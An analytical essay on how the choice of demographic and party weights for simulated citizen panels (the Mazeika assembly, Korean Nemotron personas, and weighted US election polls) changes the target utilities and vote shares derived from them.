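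Simulating only US citizens probably matters most for outcomes that concern other countries. A diagram of the method shows a model that trades five Norwegian lives for one American life before the assembly and one for one afterward, but the reported results include no exchange rates for the retrained model. A panel of Americans might or might not value the two lives equally, and including Norwegians could change the panel's valuation.

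Mazeika and colleagues give no reason for their even party split, but it is defensible if the aim is a model that favours neither major party. A developer with that aim can give the two equal weight whatever the polls show. Representing the public is also a reasonable aim, but it requires different targets, based on the parties' actual shares and including the many Americans who identify with neither. Mazeika and colleagues claim to represent the population, but their party weights are better suited to making a model that favours neither party.

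The missing details about the census records matter less and would be simple to settle. The Census Bureau publishes a weight with each person's record, roughly the number of residents it represents. A draw that ignores these weights reflects the makeup of the file rather than that of the population. The survey also covers residents of all ages. About a fifth of Americans are under 18, so without an age limit roughly three panels in four would include a child, and the coin toss would assign some young children a political party. The experimenters may well have used the weights and removed the children without saying so.

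Party was assigned at random, so half the personas in every state, age group and ethnic group are Democrats. Whether this distorts the panel share depends on how party and the other attributes combine to affect opinion. Suppose 40 per cent of a population are urban Democrats, 40 per cent are rural Republicans, and urban Republicans and rural Democrats make up 10 per cent each. If 90 per cent of urban Democrats, 10 per cent of rural Republicans and 50 per cent of each of the two smaller groups want a tram, overall support is 50 per cent. Assigning party at random makes each group a quarter of the panel, and support is still 50 per cent, because the effects of party and place add up and only the totals for each attribute matter. But if only 30 per cent of each smaller group want the tram, true support is 46 per cent and support in the randomised panel is 40 per cent, even though the panel has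 the same overall shares of each party and place as the population.

Instructions about party can have the same effect as weighting. Mazeika and colleagues' prompt tells every simulated citizen to answer in line with the profile's biases and beliefs, but it also tells Democrats to "not assume far left ideologies" and Republicans to "not assume moderate ideologies". The two party instructions exclude far-left Democrats and moderate Republicans, and both exclusions push the panel to the right.

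The size of the instructions' effect on the panel's votes is unknown, but it can be expressed as a change of weights. Suppose 70 per cent of Democratic personas and 30 per cent of Republican ones would support a policy under a neutral prompt. If the instructions lower both figures by 4 points, the panel share falls from 50 to 46 per cent. Keeping the prompt neutral and changing the party split from 50/50 to 40/60 would have the same effect. The instructions may have been justified, because Mazeika and colleagues place most language models on the left of US politics, and simulated Republicans may have come out too mild without a correction. But they don't report the votes under a neutral prompt, so a reader can't tell whether the correction was too small or too large.

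### What six citizens can measure

When a population is evenly split, the share in a random sample of six has a standard error of √(0.25/6), or about 0.20. A single panel can easily return 33 or 67 per cent when the true figure is 50. Part of this error comes from the party coin tosses. Take a question on which 80 per cent of Democratic personas and 20 per cent of Republican ones prefer x:

| Party split among the six | Chance | Expected number of the 12,746 questions | Expected share for x |
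|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3 | 31.3% | 3,983 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 2 | 46.9% | 5,975 | 0.60 or 0.40 |
| 5 to 1 | 18.8% | 2,390 | 0.70 or 0.30 |
| 6 to 0 | 3.1% | 398 | 0.80 or 0.20 |

Fewer than a third of the questions have the intended split of three citizens from each party. In about 1 question in 32, all six citizens belong to one party. Reserving three places for each party would have required no extra resources, and it would have cut the standard error on this question from 0.20 to 0.16.

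This noise makes the training data more variable, but it doesn't bias the target as a whole. The training loss is linear in p, so its average over many random panels equals its value at the true share. Each question also gets its own six profiles, so an unrepresentative panel affects only one question.

Each outcome appears in about 55 training questions and so receives about 328 votes. For a close pair, an error of 0.20 in the vote share corresponds to an error of about 0.72 in the utility gap. By a rough calculation, averaging over 55 questions reduces the error in one outcome's score to about 0.10. That is small compared with the range of utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fit to language models, which run from about −3 to 3, but with 373 outcomes it is still enough to change the order of outcomes with similar scores.

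Asking more questions reduces chance error but not bias in the frame. Suppose the panel leaves out a group, and its absence lowers one outcome's share by 3 points in every close comparison. The outcome's score then falls by about 0.11, slightly more than the chance error. Ten times as many questions would shrink the chance error to about 0.03 but leave the bias at about 0.11.

### Robustness checks and simulated politicians

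Mazeika and colleagues test their utilities by translating the questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, introducing typing errors, and altering the capitals, punctuation and spacing. They also replace the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue", and place the questions inside long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities correlate strongly across all these versions. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, leaves correlations above 0.99.

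All of these checks use GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, answering as themselves. None of them varies the panel by redrawing the citizens, changing the party split, removing a sentence from the citizens' prompt or having another model speak for them. The checks support the claim that the measuring method is stable, but they do not test whether the target is stable.

The closest thing to a test of different voters used simulated politicians. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as a series of named American politicians and fitted utilities for each. The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left, correlate at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlate at 0.13. Sanders's and Trump's scores differ greatly but are not opposed, since a correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking reversed the other.

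These figures allow a rough estimate of what party weights could do. Treat the target as a weighted average of two sets of utilities that correlate at 0.13, have the same spread and follow a normal distribution. Starting from equal weights, the change is as follows:

| New weights | Correlation with the 50/50 target | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.985 | 5.5% |
| 70/30 | 0.944 | 10.7% |
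| 100/0 | 0.752 | 22.9% |

Even at a correlation of 0.985, about 3,800 pairs among the 373 outcomes would swap order. Tests of a target's sensitivity to weights should therefore report the number of reversed pairs as well as the correlation. The estimate probably overstates the effect for ordinary voters, who mostly differ less than Sanders and Trump do. It also averages utilities, whereas the assembly pooled votes, and the model may exaggerate the differences between the politicians.

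### A re-run that would measure the sensitivity

Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the assembly in 2025 or 2026. Later work has mostly examined models' existing preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fits separate utilities for religions, animals, countries and 136 policy proposals. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examines which real-world tasks models choose, rather than their stated preferences about outcomes.

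Two other studies come closer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses 6,000 tasks to fit separate Thurstonian scales to six personas and the model's usual assistant character. The scales correlate at 0.51 or less, so a persona can greatly change a model's fitted utilities. But these personas are characters such as a slacker and a contrarian, and the study did not pool their votes.

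*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) changes the make-up of a panel of 500 simulated Americans. Each had four attributes, assigned independently of one another, much as Mazeika and colleagues assigned party. When the researchers reallocated the 500 places among the combinations of attributes in their own generated file, one difference between two ways of collecting answers moved only from 7.26 to 7.43. This is reassuring for that one survey measure, but the test involved no utilities. Because the new allocation came from the generated file, it also did not test the panel against the real population.

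Anyone who had the original votes, labeled with each citizen's party, could run a first test of the assembly without new calls to a language model. To see the target under a 40/60 split between Democrats and Republicans, they would count each Democratic vote as 0.8 and each Republican vote as 1.2, then refit the utilities. The conference version of the Mazeika and colleagues paper links to a public repository of code and data, while its checklist says that the experiment code will be released with publication. Neither statement mentions the assembly's individual votes.

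The original votes could not show the effect of including independents, because the panel contained none. A fuller re-run would need new votes, and could proceed like this:

1. Keep the same 12,746 questions under every scheme, and ask each one in both orders. The main experiments swap the order of the outcomes, but the description of the assembly doesn't mention doing so.
2. For each question, draw 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 independents, all adults, and store every vote with the full profile. This takes about 1.5 million one-letter replies.
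3. Compute the panel shares under several weighting schemes. These should include the original coin toss, the parties' shares in a good survey, and weights that link party to age, state and ethnicity.
4. Refit the utilities under each scheme with the same settings, then compare the order of pairs, the gaps and any exchange rates.
5. Ask a subset of the questions again without the two instructions about party, and again with a different answering model. No reweighting of stored votes can reproduce these changes.

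Reusing the same votes under every weighting scheme matters more than the size of the panel. Suppose an analyst wants to know how changing the party weights from 50/50 to 40/60 affects the share on one close question. With a fresh panel of six for each scheme, the standard error of the difference is 29 points. Reweighting the same six votes, three from each party, reduces it to 4 points, because most of the chance error is common to both schemes and cancels. Reweighting the votes of 20 citizens from each party reduces it to 1.6 points.

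The analyst would still have to separate the remaining chance error from the effect of the weights. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* has a usable method, which resamples its items 1,000 times, refits the utilities each time, and gives every model under comparison the same resample. For a panel, the analyst would resample the citizens and apply every weighting scheme to each resample. This works only if the citizens are distinct. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, 500 personas produced only 57 to 120 different prompts, and the model gave nearly the same answer each time it saw the same prompt. Counting all 500 as independent would make the results look far more precise than they were.

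The last step is to retrain the 8B model on the two targets that differ most, several times on each with different random seeds, and test every copy against both sets of panel shares. If each copy fits its own target clearly better than the other one, the choice of demographic weights affected the trained model. If copies trained on different targets differ no more than copies trained on the same target, the choice had no detectable effect on the model.

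## Synthetic Koreans compared with different official statistics

Testing the simulated US assembly under other weights would require its individual votes. A designer can study one part of the problem without votes by comparing the number of personas in each cell with official population figures. Song and Hong did this for South Korea with one million personas, and how closely the personas matched the official figures depended heavily on which table they chose.

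### One set of personas and several official populations

The personas come from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of fictitious adults aged 19 to 99 that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in April 2026. A statistical model gave each one a sex, age, province, education, occupation and other attributes, and a language model wrote descriptions to match. Hugging Face's announcement, *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics*, describes every persona as "demographically accurate". NVIDIA names the agencies whose statistics it used, but does not specify which tables it used, their dates or which groups of people they counted.

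Song and Hong sorted the personas into 204 cells (two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces) and measured the total variation distance between the personas' cell shares and the official ones. They varied the definition of the population:

| Definition | Who is included | Adults, autumn 2024 | Distance from the personas, autumn 2024 | Distance, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered residents | Korean nationals at their registered address, even if they live abroad | 43.9 million | 0.0083 | 0.0125 |
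| Census nationals | Korean nationals who usually live in Korea | 42.6 million | 0.0056 | 0.0139 |
| Census total | Census nationals plus foreign residents | 44.6 million | 0.0142 | 0.0149 |

The distance also varied with the date of the resident register. Across the 19 months tested between April 2023 and April 2026, it ranged from 0.0075 in January 2025 to 0.0222 in the worst-fitting month. For April 2026, when NVIDIA released the personas, it was 0.0181.

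Most of the change over time comes from an ageing population. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2 per cent of registered adults in January 2025 and 16.3 per cent in April 2026. They make up 15.2 per cent of the personas, which matches the earlier register and falls short of the later one. The shortage in the April 2026 comparison is therefore not evidence that NVIDIA's method has trouble producing old people. Between those dates the register changed by 0.0160, more than twice the personas' smallest distance from it. The census figures for nationals changed by 0.0127 in one year, also more than twice the personas' distance from the 2024 figures.

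The 2024 census of nationals was the closest table Song and Hong tried, but this does not prove that NVIDIA used it. A designer who uses these personas as a sampling frame therefore can't say exactly which population they represent.

Raking the personas to each month's totals for sex, age and province left distances between 0.0067 and 0.0094. The range across months fell from 0.0147 to 0.0027. A designer still has to choose a month, because raking brings the personas close to whichever month the designer picks, and the months differ from one another. Weights raked to January 2025 and weights raked to April 2026 are at least 0.015 apart, because each set reproduces its own month's age totals exactly.

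### Finer cells and empty cells

Six age groups are fairly coarse. Song and Hong repeated the comparison with five-year age groups and then with single years of age:

| Age groups | Cells | Empty cells | Distance, April 2026 register | After raking | Distance, 2024 census nationals | After raking | Expected from chance after raking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six groups | 204 | 0 | 0.0181 | 0.0073 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 | 0.0042 to 0.0054 |
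| Five-year | 544 | 1 | 0.0265 | 0.0115 | 0.0086 | 0.0080 | 0.0070 to 0.0082 |
| Single years | 2,754 | 25 | 0.0421 | 0.0219 | 0.0371 | 0.0211 | 0.0167 to 0.0179 |

Splitting a cell can never reduce the distance, because a surplus of 71-year-olds no longer cancels a shortage of 78-year-olds. Chance also accounts for some of the increase. The last column shows the distance that remains after drawing a million records at random from the official distribution and raking them. The personas are about as close to the 2024 census as such a draw until the cells are single years of age. The same personas can therefore be 0.6 or 4.2 points from the population, depending on the table and the size of the cells.

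Poststratification worked with 204 cells because the smallest held 246 personas. The weights for April 2026 ran from 0.87 to 1.24, inside the limits that Korean rules set for election polls, and reduced the effective sample size by only 0.2 per cent. With finer cells the method fails, because some cells are empty and have no personas to weight. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026), an earlier audit of the same dataset, reports that some cells for men aged 90 to 97 are empty, while every province has too many men aged 99. Merging all the men aged 90 or over would fix this with little loss of detail, since there are so few of them.

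A working panel is much smaller than a million personas, though, so its cells are much more likely to be empty. If a designer draws 1,000 personas at random, the smallest of the 204 cells will be empty about 78 per cent of the time. With 10,000 personas, the figure is still 9 per cent. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of personas in each cell before drawing them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* describes a panel of 640 Nemotron personas built this way, with four in each of 160 cells of sex, age, education and region.

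Another remedy is to use data from larger groups. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, Kang (2026) built simulated voters from a census sample of 794,342 people, sorted by age, sex, province, education and marital status. These attributes allow 7,616 combinations, of which the sample contained 5,790. Many of the missing combinations, such as widowed teenagers with postgraduate degrees, hardly exist in the population either, so a panel can omit them. Kang then assigned each voter a political orientation using a separate survey, which had few respondents in many groups. Where a group had fewer than five, Kang used the average for the region or, failing that, the country. This gives every group a value but hides how small groups differ from the rest of their region or country.

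### How far the choice of table can move a target

Once the personas have voted, switching from no weights to weights based on the April 2026 register can change the panel share for an outcome by at most 1.81 points, even if some cells vote unanimously for it and others unanimously against it. If support ranges from 30 to 70 per cent across cells, the limit is 0.7 points.

Real survey answers suggest that the usual effect is even smaller. In a Korean survey that *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* uses as a benchmark, 51 per cent of people aged 19 to 29 put environmental protection ahead of economic growth, compared with 81 per cent of those aged 60 and over. This is the largest age gap among the benchmark's eight questions. If the personas in each age group answered as the survey's respondents did, correcting the age groups to April 2026 would raise support for the environment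 by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

A shift of 1.81 percentage points changes the fitted utility gap by 0.064 if the starting share is 50 per cent and by 0.16 if it is 90 per cent. If panel shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, at most 3.6 per cent of pairs would be close enough to 50 per cent for such a shift to reverse which option is preferred. Exchange rates are more sensitive, since a change of 0.064 in the gap raises the rate by 29 per cent when the curve has a slope of 0.25 and nearly doubles it when the slope is 0.10.

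Kang puts the winning margin in the 2022 South Korean presidential election at 0.73 points, so moving 0.37 points of the vote from the winner to the runner-up would have changed the outcome. Correcting the April 2026 shortage of people aged 70 and over raises that group's weight by 1.13 points. In a vote that close, the correction would change the winner if support for the runner-up were about 33 points higher in that group than among the people whose weight was reduced. Gaps of this size occur in Korean politics. Kang reports a 58-point difference between two provinces in the 2022 election.

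These limits apply to tables of roughly the same date. The register changed by 0.0160 in 15 months, so a table three years out of date could be nearly 0.04 away from the current one. A designer can avoid that error with almost no effort.

### Do personas answer like the people in their cell?

The 1.81-point limit applies to the gap between the panel and the real public only if the personas in each cell answer as real people in that cell would. Song and Hong stated this assumption but did not test it.

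Two studies that used the same personas give strong evidence against it. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, the OpenAI model GPT-6-sol answered for the 640 personas, choosing between two policies on each of eight questions. Across demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a policy differed from the share of real respondents by an average of 29 percentage points. For the four environmental questions, the researchers could also weight the personas to the survey's exact mix of sex, age, education and region, which reduced the average error from 25.0 points to 24.2.

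Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, asked about 8,000 personas whether they used services such as video streaming and short-form video. After they weighted the answers to match the sex and age mix of a national survey, the average error was still 17.0 points with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.8 points with LG's EXAONE. Gemini underestimated streaming among people in their sixties by 64 points, apparently because of a stereotype that digital services are for the young, while EXAONE tended to say yes too often. These questions concern habits rather than preferences between outcomes, so the exact errors may not carry over to a target utility. But both studies found errors many times larger than any that the choice of official table could cause.

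Errors within cells also distort the effect of the weights. One of the eight policy questions asks whether the government should put childcare services ahead of a better school curriculum. Among the personas, 60 per cent of single people and 88 per cent of married people chose childcare. In the real survey, the figures were 62 and 55 per cent. Moving ten points of weight from single to married people would therefore raise the panel share by 2.8 points, when real opinion would fall by 0.7, so in this case a more accurate weight would make the target less accurate. Across 110 comparisons between groups, the personas got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties.

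### Attributes that the cells leave out

Even if every persona answered perfectly, matching sex, age and province would leave other differences inside the cells, such as in nationality. Over the 204 cells, the 2024 census of nationals and the census total are only 0.0131 apart. But foreign residents were 4.3 per cent of the adults in the census total, so the distance would be 0.043 if nationality were one of the attributes. If 49 per cent of nationals and 80 per cent of foreign residents favoured easier naturalisation, the proposal would have 50.3 per cent support in the whole population despite losing among nationals.

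Weighting the personas to the census total would probably not capture this, because it gives more weight to Koreans of the same sex, age and province as the foreign residents. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended*, a longer version of the dataset, lists fields for blood pressure and drinking habits but not for nationality, religion, party or ideology.

The dataset includes education, but Bae found that the share of personas with a bachelor's degree is 7.1 percentage points too high and the share with a postgraduate degree is 2.4 points too high. Any set of cells that includes education must therefore be at least 0.095 from the official figures, five times the distance Song and Hong found for April 2026.

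Bae's main finding concerns combinations of attributes. NVIDIA discloses that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation independently, with no allowance for their combined effects. Bae compared the results with official and institutional figures:

| Group | Nemotron personas | Reference figures |
|---|---|---|
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
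| Women among managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Women among clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 40.2% | 83.0% |
| Men on active military service | 1.1% of ages 19 to 25 | 26 to 29% of ages 19 to 22 |

The personas have the right proportion of women overall but spread them too evenly across jobs. The size of this mismatch depends partly on how 2,120 job titles are sorted into nine official groups. With automatic sorting, the link between sex and occupation is 58 per cent as strong as in the official figures, below the 70 per cent that Bae set as a passing mark. With titles that Bae checked by hand, it is 71 to 73 per cent as strong. The figures for graduates also overstate the problem somewhat because they come from a survey of people who had left university less than two years earlier, but restricting the comparison to personas aged 23 to 26 did not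 eliminate the gap.

Some combinations of attributes are realistic. The personas' first names suit their sex and year of birth, marital status varies with sex much as it should, and sex, age and province fit together well. The raked personas' distance from the April 2026 register is 0.0073 for these last three attributes, but it would be 0.0520 if the three were unrelated in the dataset, even with correct totals. Song and Hong's favourable result is compatible with Bae's unfavourable one because they concern different combinations.

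The effect of a faulty combination on a target depends on how many people it affects. The missing conscripts are the most striking error in the table, but conscripts make up only about 0.6 per cent of Korean adults, so leaving them out can't move a national panel share by more than about 0.6 points, even on a question about conscription. The errors in sex and occupation are less striking but affect more people. With service workers excluded and each occupation kept at its size in the dataset, about 45,000 of the million personas would need a different sex to match the official shares, a distance of 0.045. Most pairs would still move very little, because such an error only matters when the gap between men and women in the same job varies from job to job.

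Bae advises against using the dataset to estimate Korean attitudes. This seems right, but the advice is based on a test of how well people's occupations could be predicted, and the audit did not measure attitudes. The evidence about attitudes comes from the survey comparisons above.

Within one country, then, the choice between current official tables for sex, age and province will rarely affect a target, except on close pairs and unstable exchange rates. The choice of source may matter more for political attributes, because the reference figures disagree much more. Kang describes two sources for the political orientation of South Koreans. In the Korean General Social Survey, respondents must place themselves on a five-point scale, and about 34 per cent are conservative, 33 per cent moderate and 33 per cent progressive. Gallup Korea accepts "don't know" as an answer, and when Kang counts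 those respondents as moderates, the split is 26 per cent conservative, 48 per cent moderate and 26 per cent progressive. The distance between the two distributions is 0.15, about eight times the distance between the personas and the April 2026 register.

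## One election poll weighted in several ways

US pollsters also have to choose between political benchmarks that disagree. Clinton (2024), in *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions*, showed how much the choice can matter by weighting a single election poll in eleven ways. Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump ranged from 0.9 to 9.0 points, even though the respondents' answers stayed the same. The respondents were real people choosing between candidates, so applying the findings to a target utility is an inference, but a designer who reweights the stored votes of a simulated panel does the same calculation.

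### Eleven sets of weights for 1,718 people

The survey reached 1,924 registered voters in October 2024. Clinton removed those who were unsure of their choice or had left out demographic details. The remaining 1,718 favoured Harris by 51.6 to 45.5 per cent. Clinton then weighted them to match the sex, age, race, education and region of the voters in an earlier election. Some versions also weighted them to match a benchmark for party, or the 2020 result plus an assumed share of voters who had not voted in 2020. A last adjustment gave more weight to people who said they were more likely to vote.

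| Weights | Harris's lead | Lead with the likely-voter adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | – |
| 2016 demographics | 7.3 | – |
| 2020 demographics | 9.0 | – |
| 2022 demographics | 8.8 | – |
| 2020 demographics and Pew's party shares | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 2020 demographics and Gallup's party shares | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, 5% new voters | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, 15% new voters | 6.7 | 6.9 |

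Demographic weights raised Harris's lead mainly because the sample had too few women and too many people with no more than a high school education. The choice of election year changed the lead by at most 1.7 points. Adding party to the weights cut the lead by 5.1 points with Pew's benchmark and by 8.1 with Gallup's, so the choice between these two respected sources mattered more than the choice of year. The assumption about new voters changed the lead by 1.5 points, and the likely-voter adjustment changed it by at most 0.4.

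Weighting by party had such a large effect because the sample's party mix was far from both benchmarks and supporters of different parties vote very differently. Under the 2020 demographic weights, 40 per cent of respondents were Democrats and 31 per cent Republicans. Clinton gives Pew's shares as 33 and 32 per cent and Gallup's as 28 and 31, with everyone else independent. Matching Pew therefore moves 7 per cent of the total weight and matching Gallup 12 per cent. Either way, Harris's lead fell by about 0.7 points for each point of weight moved.

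Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024) found much smaller effects by comparing published national polls from different firms. Polls that weighted on party were only 0.1 points better for Trump than those that didn't, after allowing for differences such as interview method, and polls that weighted on past vote were 0.2 points better for Harris. The two results are compatible because party weights do little to a sample that already has the right party mix, and a firm whose samples are usually balanced has less reason to use them. Clinton's sample had nine points more Democrats than Republicans, so the weights had a large gap to adjust. That gap may have been an error, if Democrats were keener to answer this poll, or it may have reflected a larger share of Democrats among that year's voters.

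### Why party has no census

A designer can look up how many women or 40-year-olds live in the United States, but there is no official count of people who consider themselves Democrats. According to Good Authority, pollsters who weight on party usually take their targets from other polls.

People's answers about party affiliation also change over time. In *Quarterly Party Affiliation* (2025), Gallup asks people how they see themselves "as of today", then asks independents which party they lean towards. Counting these leaners, Republicans led by four points in the last quarter of 2024 and Democrats led by eight a year later, according to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026). A panel weighted to the first figure would have been out of date within a year, before many developers could have finished using it.

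Pew and Gallup disagree even about the same period. In 2025 Gallup put Democrats five points ahead, counting leaners, while Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* showed the parties tied. Pew's 2026 survey, which ran from January to June, gave Democrats a four-point lead. Gallup had them ahead by ten points in the first quarter, as ABC News (2026) reported, and by eleven in October, according to The Daily Beast's *Damning New Poll Delivers Historic Blow to Republicans* (2026). Part of the difference may come from their interview methods. Gallup telephones people, whereas Pew writes to a sample of addresses and accepts answers on paper, online or by phone. Pew Research Center's *National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* notes that the method of interview can influence political answers.

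Figures attributed to the same pollster can also differ. Pew's table for 2024 lists 29 per cent of adults as Democrats and 29 per cent as Republicans, while the Pew figures Clinton used are 33 and 32 per cent. Clinton doesn't explain the difference, which might come from a different population, such as registered voters. The two sets of figures are 0.07 apart in total variation distance, slightly more than the 0.06 between the Pew and Gallup figures Clinton used.

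### How far an even split is from the benchmarks

The distance between the simulated US assembly's even party split and a benchmark equals the share of the population that belongs to neither party, as long as neither party has more than half the population.

| Benchmark | Democrats | Republicans | Distance from 50/50 | Democrats with leaners | Republicans with leaners | Distance from 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
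| Pew, as Clinton used it in 2024 | 33% | 32% | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| Gallup, as Clinton used it in 2024 | 28% | 31% | 0.41 | – | – | – |
| Pew, 2025 | 28% | 31% | 0.41 | 46% | 46% | 0.08 |
| Gallup, 2025 average | 27% | 27% | 0.46 | 47% | 42% | 0.11 |
| Pew, January to June 2026 | 29% | 28% | 0.43 | 47% | 43% | 0.10 |
| Gallup, October 2026 report | – | – | – | 50% | 39% | 0.11 |

The Korean personas were 0.018 from the April 2026 resident register, so the assembly's party mix was about 20 times as far from the 2024 benchmarks. That comparison is a little unfair because NVIDIA built its personas to match Korean demographics, while Mazeika and colleagues do not appear to have tried to match the parties' real shares. It is fairer to compare the references themselves. Clinton's versions of Pew and Gallup are 0.06 apart across three groups, whereas the Korean register changed by 0.016 in 15 months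 across 204 groups.

How a designer classifies leaners matters more than which pollster they choose. Pew Research Center counts leaners as partisans because their views are much closer to those of the party they lean towards than to those of independents who lean the other way. On that definition, the assembly's even split is about 0.1 from any recent benchmark. A designer who uses this definition must still decide how to describe leaners to the model, because a persona labelled "Democrat" may answer differently from one labelled "independent who leans Democratic". The assembly used only plain party labels such as "Democrat".

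Polls can also be weighted by past vote, using official returns as the target, but people misreport how they voted. Morris (2026), in *These 2024 Trump voters no longer admit to voting for him*, compared 2,028 respondents' current answers with their answers from when they joined the survey panel. Six per cent of those who had originally reported a Trump vote no longer did so, and about half of these now said they had voted for Harris. Most of those who changed their answer to Harris disapproved of Trump's performance. The respondents who still report a Trump vote are therefore more loyal to him than his actual voters as a whole, and weighting them up to his official share makes the poll too Republican. Morris had earlier estimated that this reduced the Democrats' lead in voting for the House of Representatives by about 0.8 points.

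Past vote would be a better weighting variable for a simulated panel than for a poll. The totals are known from election results, and the designer assigns each persona's vote, so there are no recall errors. The designer would still have to include non-voters, whose preferences don't appear in election returns.

### Polls that agree on the total and differ on the groups

Pollsters' published results in 2024 mostly differed less than Clinton's poll might suggest. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues reviewed that year's polls for the American Association for Public Opinion Research in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*. In battleground states, the typical spread between presidential polls of the same state (the standard deviation of their leads) was 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020. The researchers tested whether firms had adjusted their results towards the average and found no evidence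 of it. They think the most likely reason for the smaller spread is that more firms were using similar samples and similar political weights.

They also took the raw answers from more than 50 samples and weighted them all in the same way:

| Weights | Average error towards Democrats | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 points | 7.6 |
| Common demographics | 5.5 points | 4.0 |
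| Common demographics and 2020 vote | 3.4 points | 4.1 |

The last row covers fewer samples because some firms had not recorded respondents' 2020 votes. All of the reduction in spread comes from the demographic weights, and adding past vote then brings the average closer to the result. Demographic weights helped here but had moved Clinton's sample further towards Harris, who lost, so their effect depends on who happens to answer the poll.

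Polling firms that weight to similar targets tend to get similar totals, and they can all be wrong, so the agreement between firms is not evidence that weights are unimportant. If every developer assigned parties to simulated citizens by coin toss, their target values might also agree closely.

The polls agreed much less about particular groups. Some showed Harris 25 points ahead among Hispanic voters, while others showed her behind. Estimates for young adults, white graduates and independents varied by 15 to 20 points. Small samples explain some of this, but Pasek and colleagues also point to differences in question wording, sampling, weighting and how the groups were defined. Most polls did agree on which candidate each group favoured.

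When surveys disagree about a group's views, the disagreement can affect a target utility as soon as someone changes the weights. Suppose two panels each split evenly on an outcome, and Hispanic personas carry 12 per cent of the weight in both. Of these personas, 62.5 per cent support the outcome in the first panel and 49 per cent in the second. If the designer doubles their weight to 24 per cent to represent a different population, total support becomes 51.7 per cent in the first panel and 49.9 per cent in the second, so the first panel favours the outcome and the second opposes it. Reversal weights and the unanimity test depend on the same group figures, so they are less certain than the panel total. A cell with 53 per cent in favour should not count as safely in favour when another reasonable survey could have found 47 per cent.

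### When the wrong people answer

Weighting rests on the assumption that people who answered a poll have the same views as people in the same cell who didn't. To see what happens when this fails, write W(c) and S(c) for a cell's true weight and true share in favour, and w(c) and s(c) for the poll's. The error in the total has two parts:

Σ w(c)s(c) − Σ W(c)S(c) = Σ (w(c) − W(c)) S(c) + Σ w(c) (s(c) − S(c))

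The first sum is the error from wrong weights and the second is the error from wrong votes. Correct weights remove the first but can increase the second. The independents in Clinton's sample split 51 to 49 for Harris. If her true share among independents had been 45 per cent, raising their weight from 29 to 41 per cent would have increased the error from their votes from 1.7 to 2.5 points. Clinton warns that weighting up unrepresentative independents could make a poll less accurate even if their new share of the electorate were correct.

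Something similar may have happened with new voters. The people in Clinton's sample who had not voted in 2020 favoured Harris by 58 to 42, so assuming a larger share of new voters increased her lead. Pasek and colleagues found that polls generally had too few of these voters, which supports the larger share, but also that the new voters who turned out leaned Republican. Giving the group a more realistic weight therefore moved the poll further from the result, since Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. Some of Clinton's respondents in this group presumably did not vote this time either, which could explain part of the difference between them and the new voters who turned out.

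A poll weighted by party can have the right number of Trump voters but too many from Democratic areas. Morris (2026), in *Polls may have too few Trump voters from red America*, reports on a poll in which 15 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters lived in the most Democratic zip codes, even after weighting. Only about 7 per cent of his actual votes came from those areas, and his voters there are much more willing than his other voters to back Democrats for Congress. The simulated assembly assigned party without regard to place. That method would put about 20 per cent of Republicans in those zip codes, although the assembly's profiles specified only a state.

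Simulated panels have no non-respondents, because every persona answers. By inference, the pollster's assumption gives way to the one that failed in the Korean surveys, that personas answer like the people in their cell. It is also harder to defend in principle. If a fraction r of a cell would answer a poll, the error in the cell's share is

s(c) − S(c) = (1 − r) × (share among those who answer − share among those who don't)

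A poll with a low response rate can have a large error, but it still contains the views of some real members of the cell. A simulated cell contains no real views, so there is no such formula for its error, which could be large even where people who answer polls are typical of the cell. Non-response may also affect the simulation, because people who avoid pollsters may write little about politics online, in which case the model will have learned less about them from its training text. A pollster can try to reach these people by post or telephone, but a designer learns nothing about what they think by generating more personas to represent them.

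### From a lead to a utility gap

The same arithmetic applies to reweighting a panel of simulated citizens. A lead is the difference between two shares, so Clinton's 8-point range in Harris's lead corresponds to a change of about 4 points in her share of the panel, from 50.4 to 54.5 per cent if we ignore other candidates. On the Thurstonian scale with equal variances, the utility gap runs from 0.02 to 0.16. Harris stays ahead throughout, but a fitted exchange rate would differ between the two extremes by a factor of 1.8 if the utility curve had a slope of 0.25, and by a factor of about 4 if the slope were 0.10.

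Changing the balance between Democrats and Republicans should usually shift other outcomes less than it shifts the election poll, because few choices divide Americans by party as sharply as a presidential election.

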